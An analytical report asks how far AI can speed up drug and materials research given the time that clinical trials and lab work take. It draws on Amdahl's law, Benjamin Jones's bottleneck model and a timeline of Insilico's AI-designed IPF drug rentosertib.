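# Whether AI-Accelerated Science Remains Bottlenecked by Clinical Trials and Physical Experiments

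## What the claim is and how a medicine or material gets from idea to use

Language models and more specialised artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the desk work of scientific research, including searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing molecules and analysing data. *Nature* has published accounts of two such systems, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Each system finished in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. Scientists and AI developers disagree about how much sooner new medicines and materials will reach people as a result.

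One side holds that physical work is the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. On this view, even if AI makes the thinking in research almost free, transformative impact still has to wait for wet-laboratory work (growing cells, breeding mice, running reactions), human trials, and fabrication (making physical things at a useful scale). "Transformative" means a change comparable to the industrial revolution, which forecasters often quantify as a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. Twice as many new drugs a year would greatly help patients but would still fall well short of that.

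In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman describes what slows research in his field. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and breeding a mouse colony to the right genotype takes many months. Ethics boards, biosafety committees and university lawyers add further delays. Blekhman points out that if reading and hypothesis-making take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens it by less than 5%. He uses the 5% as an illustration and cites no measurement for it. The economist Charles Jones has turned the same intuition into a growth model.

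Blekhman's best example only partly supports his argument. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs. The speed came from an in-house animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby, so Blekhman is right that AI was not the cause. But much of the delay that Capable removed came from queueing and paperwork, not from biology.

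Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that finish each year. Physical steps set a minimum latency, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. For the bottleneck claim to hold, physical steps must also limit either throughput or the number of rounds of learning that fit into a decade, by enough to keep progress from being transformative.

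### Capability timelines and impact timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI can do the work, while an impact timeline is a forecast of when the results change health, output or daily life. If physical steps are a bottleneck, the impact may come years or decades after the capability, and two forecasters who agree on when AI will match the best scientists may still disagree widely about life expectancy in 2040.

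Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished between when powerful AI will arrive and when its benefits will follow in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave 90% odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and suggested one year, perhaps two, or at a stretch five. Medicine has its own delays, because once a drug is discovered, somebody has to manufacture it, get it through the regulator and distribute it. COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach people generally, by his account, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. The delay matters to Anthropic because a company that buys data centres for one date can go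 bankrupt if the revenue arrives a year later.

Confusing the two timelines leads to mistakes in both directions. When the AI newsletter Transformer examined the industry's promises to cure cancer, no drug labeled "AI-discovered" had reached the market. Their absence is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a drug that entered human trials in 2022 would still be in them at the usual pace. Likewise, a model's high score on a chemistry benchmark is very little help in predicting when patients will get a new drug.

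### From target to approved drug

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity researchers think drives a disease. Chemists or biologists then look for a molecule that acts on the target. They improve it through repeated design-make-test cycles, in which they propose a variant, produce it, measure how strongly it binds and how it behaves in cells, and use the results to choose the next variant. Researchers then test the most promising molecules in animals to look for toxic effects and estimate a safe dose. In the United States, the developer must then file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving the drug to a person.

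Trials in people come in three phases. Phase 1 tests mainly safety, in a small group. Phase 2 tests for the first signs of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 is meant to prove the benefit in a large group, normally against a placebo or the existing treatment. The developer then submits the evidence to the regulator, which reviews it and decides whether to approve the drug.

The work before human trials takes about 31 months on average and the clinical phase about 95, according to figures from a 2016 study cited by ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department. Clinical work also accounts for 69% of research and development costs. At those durations, an AI system that cut the work before the first human dose to almost no time would shorten the total by about a quarter.

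Newer estimates for the clinical part are longer. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median at 10 years for 2025. According to an IQVIA executive's article in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), it was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, and the 2025 figure equals the 2022 peak. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The idle intervals between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The clinical part therefore got longer in a year when drug companies were signing AI discovery deals.

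A separate IQVIA white paper gives a median of about 8 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. It uses a different measure, so the two numbers do not conflict. The time varies by disease, from about 7.6 years for infectious disease to 9.2 for immunology. In cancer, the middle half of programmes took between 5.7 and 11.8 years. A six-year spread within one field suggests that a fair amount of the time is not fixed by biology. Part of the total time goes to waiting for a disease to run its course, which nobody can speed up, and part goes to recruitment, committee decisions and gaps between trials.

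A drug that entered Phase 1 had a 6.7% chance of approval on data for 2014 to 2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). The heaviest losses come in Phase 2. In trials between 2011 and 2020, only 28.9% of drugs moved on from that phase, which was also the longest at 3.6 years, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association. Losses are heaviest there because Phase 2 is usually the first test of whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. A molecule can do exactly what its designers intended and still fail because they chose the wrong target.

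### From predicted compound to usable material

A new material goes through a shorter process than a medicine, and for most uses no agency requires staged trials. Researchers first calculate whether a compound should be stable and have the property they want, such as letting lithium ions through quickly. Chemists then have to synthesise it. The calculation usually gives no recipe, so they may try many starting powders, temperatures and heating times before the compound forms, if it forms at all. They then characterise the product, using X-rays to check which compound they made and measuring the property itself. Scale-up takes production from grams to tonnes, with cheaper ingredients and bigger equipment, and impurities that were harmless in the laboratory may cause problems. Finally, in qualification, a manufacturer of batteries or jet engines, for example, loads, heats and cycles samples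 until it knows how they fail.

In materials development, only prediction is purely computational. But many synthesis and measurement steps take hours or days, so materials researchers can learn from their mistakes far faster than researchers running clinical trials. The long waits tend to come in scale-up and qualification. Even then, engineers can age a sample artificially with heat or heavy loads to infer how it will behave over years of normal use, an option doctors lack.

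### Amodei's case that the limits will loosen

The best-known optimistic forecast is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct robots and people. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make the progress that would take human scientists 50 to 100 years.

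Amodei thinks other factors limit how much intelligence can achieve at once. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much more progress a field gets from more or better thinking while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He names five things that limit those returns. Processes in the outside world run at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many shortcuts. Finally, physical laws cannot be broken.

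He argues that all of these limits hold in the short run, but that all except the physical laws loosen somewhat over time, because intelligence can be used to reduce them. AI might find a cell-culture method that replaces an animal experiment, design an instrument that collects the missing data, or help reform the trial system.

His argument for biology rests on a few discoveries, about one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, like the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes better thinkers could find such tools at ten times the present rate or more. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries often come late. Biologists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to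 see that it could be used to edit genes. Many of the discoveries began as small, unfashionable projects. Most do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them in parallel.

The CRISPR delay is good evidence that scientists sometimes leave an available idea unused. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because the discoveries that look obvious in hindsight are the ones that worked, and the history of CRISPR leaves out the equally promising leads that would have taken years and come to nothing. Amodei also argues that the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from such tools, but clinical trials are a part that may not.

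He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Effective products get through trials faster, and he cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which were approved in nine months. He thinks radical change could still happen within a decade if trials delayed each drug by about a year, many drugs were tested in parallel, and only a few rounds of trial and error were needed. He does not expect a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments take a minimum amount of time, however much thinking goes into them. In a footnote, he concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it, because the studies would still be running.

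*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 critique by Ruxandra Teslo, quotes Amodei as telling Patel that trials might take one year. In the published transcript, Patel raises that possibility, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The misquotation is at most slightly unfair to Amodei, given what he wrote in his essay about a year per drug, and Teslo's objection also applies to the essay.

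### Success rate and trial duration

Teslo, a genomics PhD who co-founded a project to make clinical trials more abundant, objects that the one-year forecast confuses the success rate of trials with their duration. The success rate is the chance that a drug proves safe and effective. The duration depends on recruitment, paperwork, shipping and how long the disease takes to show a difference. Better molecules raise the success rate, but they don't make 1,000 patients enroll sooner. In osteoporosis, for example, drugs in late trials succeed unusually often, but the trials are still so long and costly that few companies run them.

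The two quantities are connected through the size of the effect. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares the average result in two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. (The rule assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.) A drug with a modest effect, *d* = 0.2, needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with *d* = 0.8 needs 25. So Amodei is right that strong drugs make for small trials, and Teslo grants that trials can stop early when the benefit is overwhelming. But a drug that is very likely to work may still have a small effect. A developer who was 99% sure of a drug with *d* = 0.2 would still need about 400 patients in each group to prove it. And if the outcome is five-year survival, researchers have to follow even a small group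 for years.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports early data showing that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase 1 at a rate of 75% over the latest three-year window, well above comparable programmes without AI. In Phase 2 they did no better than their peers, too few have reached the end of Phase 3 to analyse, and overall development did not get faster. The group is small because IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify, and most of these used AI to design a molecule against an already known target. One plausible reading is that AI is producing molecules that are safer and behave better in the body, which Phase 1 tests, but has yet to show that it picks better targets.

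Teslo argues that improvement in drug candidates depends partly on the speed of clinical trials, which complicates the expectation that success rates will climb until trials become a formality. Most AI systems in drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which are poor stand-ins for people. Near-certain predictions would need far more human data, which come from trials.

### Four replies to the bottleneck claim

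Optimists' main replies all appear in some form in Amodei's essay. One is that computer models, or better cell or animal models, could replace some of the experiments. Transformer objects that no model can learn the course of a disease that nobody has yet recorded in a living body. Another reply is to run many projects at once, which produces more results overall without making each project faster. This helps less where one experiment has to wait for the result of another. A third is that better candidates would fail less often and, if their effects are large, need smaller trials.

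The remaining reply is to change the rules. Amodei told Patel that he expects AI to discover drugs faster than the approval system can handle them, and that regulators should require less of drugs with a clear benefit. Teslo wants more early trials, and permission to start them sooner, because researchers learn the most from them. Both would like better surrogate endpoints, which are markers, such as a blood measurement, that reliably predict how patients will feel, function or survive, so that a trial doesn't have to wait for the clinical endpoint itself.

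## How much faster research goes when only part of it speeds up

Amdahl's law is a formula from computing for how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. It goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, and it originally described programs that run on many processors at once. In its usual form, as in UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a page of university lecture notes, *P* is the share of a program that can run in parallel, and 1 − *P* is the share that has to run in sequence. Extra processors shorten only the parallel share, so the program can never run more than 1/(1 − *P*) times faster. The same reasoning applies to any series of steps. If one step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

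speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For a new drug, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the usual time from discovery to a preclinical candidate (a molecule ready for formal safety testing) at five to six years or more. If that stage takes 5 years and trials and review take 10.5, the whole path takes 15.5 years. The 10.5 is an assumption, close to IQVIA's ten-year median for the clinical part. Instant discovery would cut the path to 10.5 years, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Halving the time for trials and review as well would cut it to 5.25 years, a speed-up of about 3 times. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole path would have to take about 1.6 years, so even with instant discovery, trials and review would have to run nearly seven times faster than in this example.

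Amdahl's law is consistent with both positions, because the overall speed-up depends on how long trials take. If discovery were nearly instant and trials took one year per drug, which is Amodei's figure, research would meet the tenfold target. Teslo disputes that figure. If trials take as long as they do now, the speed-up stays below twofold, however good the AI is.

Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed published speed-ups across nine research tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the paper. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They estimate that current general-purpose AI could roughly double the speed of research, and that future systems might do physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster. At those rates, a project that now spends half its time on each would go 40 times faster. But if a tenth of its time can't be shortened, because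 a tumour has to grow or a mouse has to age, and the rest is split evenly as before, the project would go only about 8 times faster.

The larger estimates also rest on thin evidence. Many of the comparisons behind them set a system's running time on a single task against an estimate of how long people take. In one, software wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues also consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. All eight called the time scientists need to adopt new tools a critical bottleneck.

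### Jones's model of a research budget

In this form Amdahl's law covers only time. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks instead how much more progress a given research budget buys as machines improve. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth model mentioned earlier.) Progress can be in anything measurable, such as survival with a particular heart disease or the efficiency of solar cells. It depends on many research tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI.

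How much faster research goes depends on three quantities. The first is the share of tasks that machines do, and the second is how good the machines are at those tasks on average. The third, which Jones calls θ (theta), is the strength of the bottlenecks, or how far a good result on one task can make up for a poor result on another.

Theta works by choosing the kind of average that combines the tasks:

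progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

where *r* is the output of each task. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task lifts everything. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst task matters. Jones gave an example in a talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026). Let every task in cancer research start with a productivity of 1, and make half of the tasks infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite. The harmonic mean only rises to 2. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," he told the audience. Amdahl's law also takes a harmonic mean, of the speeds of the parts.

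Jones then assumes that research teams divide their money among the tasks to make the most progress. At θ = −1, the best division spends on each task in proportion to the square root of its unit cost, the price of one unit of that task's output. Progress is proportional to the budget divided by *S*², where *S* is the sum of those square roots. Because spending is proportional to the same square roots, each task's share of *S* equals its share of the budget, so the budget shares are enough to calculate how progress changes when some tasks become free.

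American and OECD statistics put labour at about two-thirds of research spending, and Jones treats the remaining third as the machines' share. If *S* is 1 today, machine tasks make up 1/3 of it and human tasks 2/3. An infinitely productive machine does its task at no cost, so that task drops out of the sum. The headline results all follow from 1/*S*²:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | What is left of *S* | Progress per dollar |
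|---|---|---|
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The 2.25-fold speed-up is the product of two 1.5-fold gains. When the machine tasks become free, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast even if spending on the human tasks stays the same. Moving the freed third of the budget into the human tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again. In the drug example, discovery also took up about a third of the total time, but the speed-up stopped at 1.5. A company can move money from discovery to trials, but it can't use the years saved on discovery to shorten the trials.

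Jones includes the 1.44 figure because AI is only one kind of machine. Much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which better software doesn't make free. The 225 figure assumes that every machine task becomes infinitely productive. If AI made half of the machine tasks and 90% of the human ones infinitely productive, then by the same arithmetic *S* would be 1/6 for the remaining equipment plus 1/15 for the remaining people, and progress would be about 18 times faster. If AI automated every human task but half of the equipment costs remained, progress could be at most 36 times faster.

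Having machines do more research tasks, without doing them better, also has a limited effect. Jones assumes for his examples that machines now do half of all research tasks. If they took over the other half at their present average productivity, progress per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.25, the same as if they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do.

### What a tenfold speed-up would take

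Jones also sets the threshold for transformative AI at tenfold because, by his account, the industrial revolution raised growth to about 10 to 20 times its pre-1700 level. Reaching that threshold requires *S* to fall to about 0.32. The human tasks alone now contribute 0.67, so AI has to take over roughly half of them before tenfold is possible, even if it does its own tasks infinitely well.

Beyond that point, the productivity machines need falls quickly. If AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times more productive than today. At 80%, they have to become about 10 times more productive, and if they did everything, only about 4.4 times. For a company that wants transformative results, automating one more kind of laboratory work may therefore be worth more than another large gain in AI reasoning.

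Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses". If θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, then millions of cheap geniuses will not speed up research tenfold. But the machines in the model can also be robots that handle cell cultures, and Amodei expects his geniuses to direct robots, so whether more than half of the human tasks are out of reach depends partly on robotics.

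Even a tenfold speed-up in some fields would not carry over to the whole economy, because of what Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Each line of research improves one thing, such as solar cells or cancer drugs, and the economy combines them. Sectors that improve slowly hold back the total, just as slow tasks hold back a project. If research sped up tenfold in half of the economy's sectors and not at all in the rest, and the economy combined its sectors by a harmonic mean, the overall gain would be about 1.8 times. Jones thinks health works in a similar way. People depend on many organs, so a cure for cancer would leave them exposed to heart disease, dementia and other causes of death in old age.

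He thinks the gains could still be large. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year has transformed living standards since the industrial revolution. If AI raised it to 2.6%, which needs a speed-up of less than 1.5, people in 150 years would be about 50 times better off than today. He calls this "economically meaningful AI".

Jones expects that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, but would speed it up only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks. He often uses the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It removed a difficult step from biology and won its developers a Nobel Prize, but in his talk for the San Francisco Fed he doubted that it would speed up the discovery of cancer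 drugs tenfold, because so many experimental steps remain after a protein's shape is known. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also divide research into stages and find that AI's returns differ between them. They describe AlphaFold as a strong design aid and say that tools for generating research questions have subtler effects. They expect AI to help more in data-rich biology than in physics, where surprising observations are scarce.

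Jones would like researchers to replace such judgements with measurements. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. In the 2025 version he cites, the best system could do 21% of them. A figure like this could be used for the share of tasks in the model, though much stronger systems have come out since. He doesn't offer a similar count for drug development. In the talk he also warned against reading such scores as averages, because a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty doesn't fly, even though 98% is an excellent grade on an exam.

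### Weak points in the model

The value of θ matters a great deal, and the evidence for it is indirect. In 2019 Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they inferred it from differences among the people on research teams, not from changes in what machines could do. A slow instrument may hold back a fast program more, or less, than a weak colleague holds back a strong one, so −1 is an assumption for the seven cases in the rest of this report.

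The general formula raises 1/*S* to the power 1 − 1/θ. That power is 2 at θ = −1, 3 at θ = −1/2, and 1 at the extreme where only the worst task counts. Across that range, perfecting today's machines would multiply progress by a modest 1.5 to 3.4. If AI also took over 90% of the human tasks, the multiplier would range from 15 to more than 3,000. The model's conclusion that better machines at their present tasks won't transform a field is therefore fairly robust, but the model gives little indication of how large the gain would be if AI did nearly everything.

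Jones supports a low θ with two historical examples. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet he sees no sign that economics has sped up to match. This is a weak test because, as he admits, progress in economics is hard to measure. His example for the whole economy is better documented. Over about fifty years, the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10¹⁷, while total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, has roughly tripled. But total factor productivity covers all production, and research is only a small part of that.

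Bronwyn Hall (2025), an economist who studies innovation, commented on the paper. According to Jones, she looks more closely at how research spending divides between labour and everything else, the input his calculations depend on most. She also discusses particle physics, where computers vastly improved some central tasks but people still do a large share of the important work. One reason is that a new tool can create new human tasks. When a detector records millions of collisions a second, people have to decide which ones to keep and how to tell a discovery from an equipment fault.

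If this happens generally, Jones's figures for large-scale automation are too high, because the model assumes a fixed list of tasks. AI could take over half of today's human tasks, and new tasks for researchers could then appear.

A fixed list can also make the figures too low, because a good enough method can remove a task altogether. If a computer model or a dish of human cells could reliably predict liver damage, some slow, expensive animal studies would be unnecessary. In Benjamin Jones's model, a machine can do a task more cheaply, but nobody can skip it. Hebenstreit and colleagues also leave such replacements out of their estimates because they consider them too hard to predict. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) identifies the same assumption of a fixed list in Charles Jones's model of the whole economy. The blogger attributes their disagreement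 with him over how much weak links will hold back growth to different beliefs about how general AI's abilities will be.

In the model, doing one task better also doesn't make the others more productive, so a better-chosen drug target doesn't make a trial cheaper or more likely to succeed. In medicine, most of the optimists' case depends on better research improving trials in this way. Citeline reports that a drug entering Phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of approval, which means companies test about 15 drugs in people for each one that reaches patients. Raising that chance to 67% would bring ten times as many approvals from the same number of Phase 1 starts, although more drugs would also need large late-stage trials. So far, the AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's data have done better only in Phase 1, so there is little evidence yet for the optimists' argument.

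The multiples also describe the initial gain in the rate of progress after a sudden improvement in AI. In many fields ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and Jones cites evidence of this for computer chips and the economy as a whole. In those fields the gain would shrink over time.

### Latency and throughput

The model measures progress per research dollar and doesn't account for how long research takes. A ten-year trial counts the same as a one-month trial if they cost the same. Amdahl's law gives the time that one project takes but leaves out how many projects run in parallel.

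Suppose that 50 drugs enter trials every year, that each spends ten years in them, and that AI raises the number entering to 500 from 2030 onwards. Patients see no difference until 2040. After that, approvals rise tenfold if the drugs succeed as often as before. The length of trials postpones the increase without reducing it. It is therefore a strong objection to forecasts of transformative medicine by 2032, but a much weaker one to the claim that such medicine will eventually come.

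Computer scientists made a similar point about Amdahl's law in the 1980s. People who get more processors usually take on bigger problems rather than just running the old ones faster. If a tenth of a fixed program has to run in sequence, adding processors can make it at most ten times faster. But a machine with 100 processors that spends a tenth of its time on sequential work does about 90 times as much as a single processor could in the same time.

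Laboratories can gain in the same way. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and ran 688 experiments in 8 days. They put its speed-up at about 40 times, compared with an estimated half a day per experiment by hand. If the system ran day and night, each experiment took about four and a half hours, which is no shorter than half an ordinary working day. Nearly all of the gain came from running samples side by side around the clock.

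A shortage of staff, hospital sites and patients could stop 500 drugs a year from entering trials. In a steady flow, the number of drugs in trials at any time equals the number entering each year multiplied by the years each one spends there. If each drug spends ten years in trials, 50 entering a year means 500 in trials at once, and 500 a year means 5,000. Companies would then need about ten times the staff, sites and patients they use now, unless each trial became smaller or shorter. Halving the duration would halve the number of drugs in trials at once, so shorter trials would reduce the demand for sites as well as bring each drug to patients sooner.

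Money limits how many trials companies can run. Clinical work accounts for 69% of research and development costs, by ASPE's figures. If AI made all the other work free and companies spent the savings on trials, they could run about 1.45 times as many at today's prices. Even then, running ten times as many would take a total budget about seven times today's, or trials that cost about a seventh as much. Investors might provide some of the extra money if the new drugs were clearly better, because they would expect higher returns.

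Patients are harder to add than money. Enrolment already takes 16 months on average, and for a rare disease there may be only a few hundred eligible people in the world. If 2,000 patients a year are willing to join trials for some condition, and each trial needs 200, researchers can start only ten trials a year, however many good candidates AI proposes. Drugs with larger effects would allow more trials. By the 16/*d*² rule, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients, so the same 2,000 people could fill 40 trials. This is the strongest reason to think that better candidates would ease the limit, but it depends on AI finding drugs that work much better.

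Some learning also has to happen in sequence. If researchers need the result of one ten-year trial to design the next, three rounds take thirty years, however many trials run in parallel. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by testing several possibilities in advance, but the number of tests rises steeply. With ten options in each of three rounds, a team that waits for results runs 30 tests, while a team that tests every combination in advance runs 1,000. Testing in advance also requires knowing all the options before seeing any results, and the most useful outcome of a trial is often a possibility nobody had listed.

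## Rentosertib: an AI-designed drug on its way through trials

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The two standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that rentosertib blocks and to design the drug itself. In July 2026 the company announced a Phase 3 trial and described rentosertib as the first drug of this kind to get that far (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Dates for most stages of its development are public, so rentosertib is a good case for estimating how much of the process AI shortened.

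### How software chose the target and the molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software, PandaOmics, searched for drug targets. The software combined gene activity and other molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients with maps of how proteins interact and the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. Several methods each ranked the genes by how promising they looked as targets. The team then kept only kinases (enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them) that a small molecule could reach and that few people had pursued for this disease. TNIK ranked first.

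Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, and chemists had already published the structures of two molecules bound to it. The new idea was to block it to treat fibrosis. To check its method, the team trained its models on data from before a cutoff date and tested whether they could predict the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This shows that the software can predict which targets the industry will pursue. It is weaker evidence that the targets work, because most drugs fail in trials, including those aimed at popular targets.

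A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit the pocket in TNIK where the enzyme normally binds its fuel, ATP. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound TNIK tightly, but liver tissue cleared them too quickly and they hardly dissolved. After more rounds of redesign and testing, the team arrived at rentosertib. Related molecules from the same series reduced lung scarring in mice.

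Insilico now makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in a typical programme, so AI reduced the number of physical experiments in the design-make-test cycle, but chemists still had to run the rest. Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) put the cost of reaching a candidate at about $2.6 million and called the process "several orders of magnitude faster and cheaper" than the traditional one. The claim about speed is clearly wrong, because the company compared its 18 months with a usual three to six years, which is only two to four times faster.

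### Eleven years, stage by stage

Insilico says Phase 1 began less than 30 months after the programme started, which puts the programme's start at about August 2019. The company chose its candidate in December 2020 and announced it the following February. In November 2021, eight healthy volunteers in Australia took a tiny dose. A Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people followed in February 2022, and the company ran a second Phase 1 trial in China. The first patients joined Phase 2a in June 2023, although an earlier company post, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, gives April.

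The later dates are plans that the company presented at a July 2026 briefing, according to Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The article gives September 2025 for the first Phase 3 patient, evidently a misprint for 2026, because the company had only just launched the trial.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of programme to candidate | Aug 2019 – Dec 2020 | 16 | 12% |
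| Candidate to first human dose | Dec 2020 – Nov 2021 | 11 | 8% |
| First human dose to first Phase 2a patient | Nov 2021 – June 2023 | 19 | 14% |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 – Aug 2024 | 14 | 11% |
| End of Phase 2a to first Phase 3 patient | Aug 2024 – Sept 2026 (planned) | 25 | 19% |
| Phase 3, up to first results | Sept 2026 – Dec 2029 (planned) | 39 | 29% |
| Filing and review | Dec 2029 – Sept 2030 (planned) | 9 | 7% |
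| Total | | 133 | 100% |

AI did most of its work in the first stage, which took 16 months. Insilico says the industry usually needs 30 to 48 months for that stage. At that pace, the whole path would have taken 147 to 165 months, so the reduction was 10 to 19%. Hebenstreit and colleagues give a longer estimate for discovery, five to six years, which would make the reduction 25 to 30%. Both calculations credit AI with the entire difference, and nobody ran the same project without AI to check.

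Speeding up that first stage further would save little time. If the software had produced the candidate instantly, the total time would have fallen by another 12%, as Amdahl's law implies. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI usually speeds up the work of finding a candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". Rentosertib needs 106 months, almost nine years, to go from the first human dose to the planned approval, which is about normal for the industry.

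The disease itself requires only about 15 months of those nine years, because patients take the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and 52 weeks in Phase 3. The longest delay so far was the 25 months between the last Phase 2a visit and the planned first patient in Phase 3. In that time Insilico analysed and published the data, planned talks with regulators about a larger Phase 2b trial, and then decided to skip that trial in China. It was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Cutting this gap to six months would have saved 19 months, more than instant discovery would have.

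### The Phase 2a trial

The trial took place at 22 sites in China and enrolled 71 patients. Researchers randomly assigned 17 to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses of rentosertib: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, and 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. About half of the patients also took one of the standard drugs. Treatment lasted 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, with lung function as a secondary measure.

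The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's account, reports the results its scientists published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL), while patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL). A gain is unusual because even treated patients with this disease normally decline.

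The difference between the groups is less certain than the headline figure. It averages about 119 mL, but combining the two published intervals gives a rough 95% interval from about 10 mL in favour of placebo to almost 250 mL in favour of the drug. The result is promising, but chance could still explain it.

Single patients could also strongly affect the results. Two people, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, an error of that size moves the average by about 35 mL, almost a third of the apparent benefit. The researchers also analysed the data without these two patients.

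The published intervals imply that changes in lung capacity varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 190 mL. A true benefit of 119 mL would then be an effect size *d* of about 0.6. Under the 16/*d*² rule, a trial would need about 40 patients in each group to detect that benefit reliably, but this trial had 17 or 18.

The true effect may well be smaller, because 60 mg once a day was the best of three doses, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect. Patients on 30 mg twice a day took the same daily total but improved less. A difference in peak blood levels of the drug might explain this, or it might be chance.

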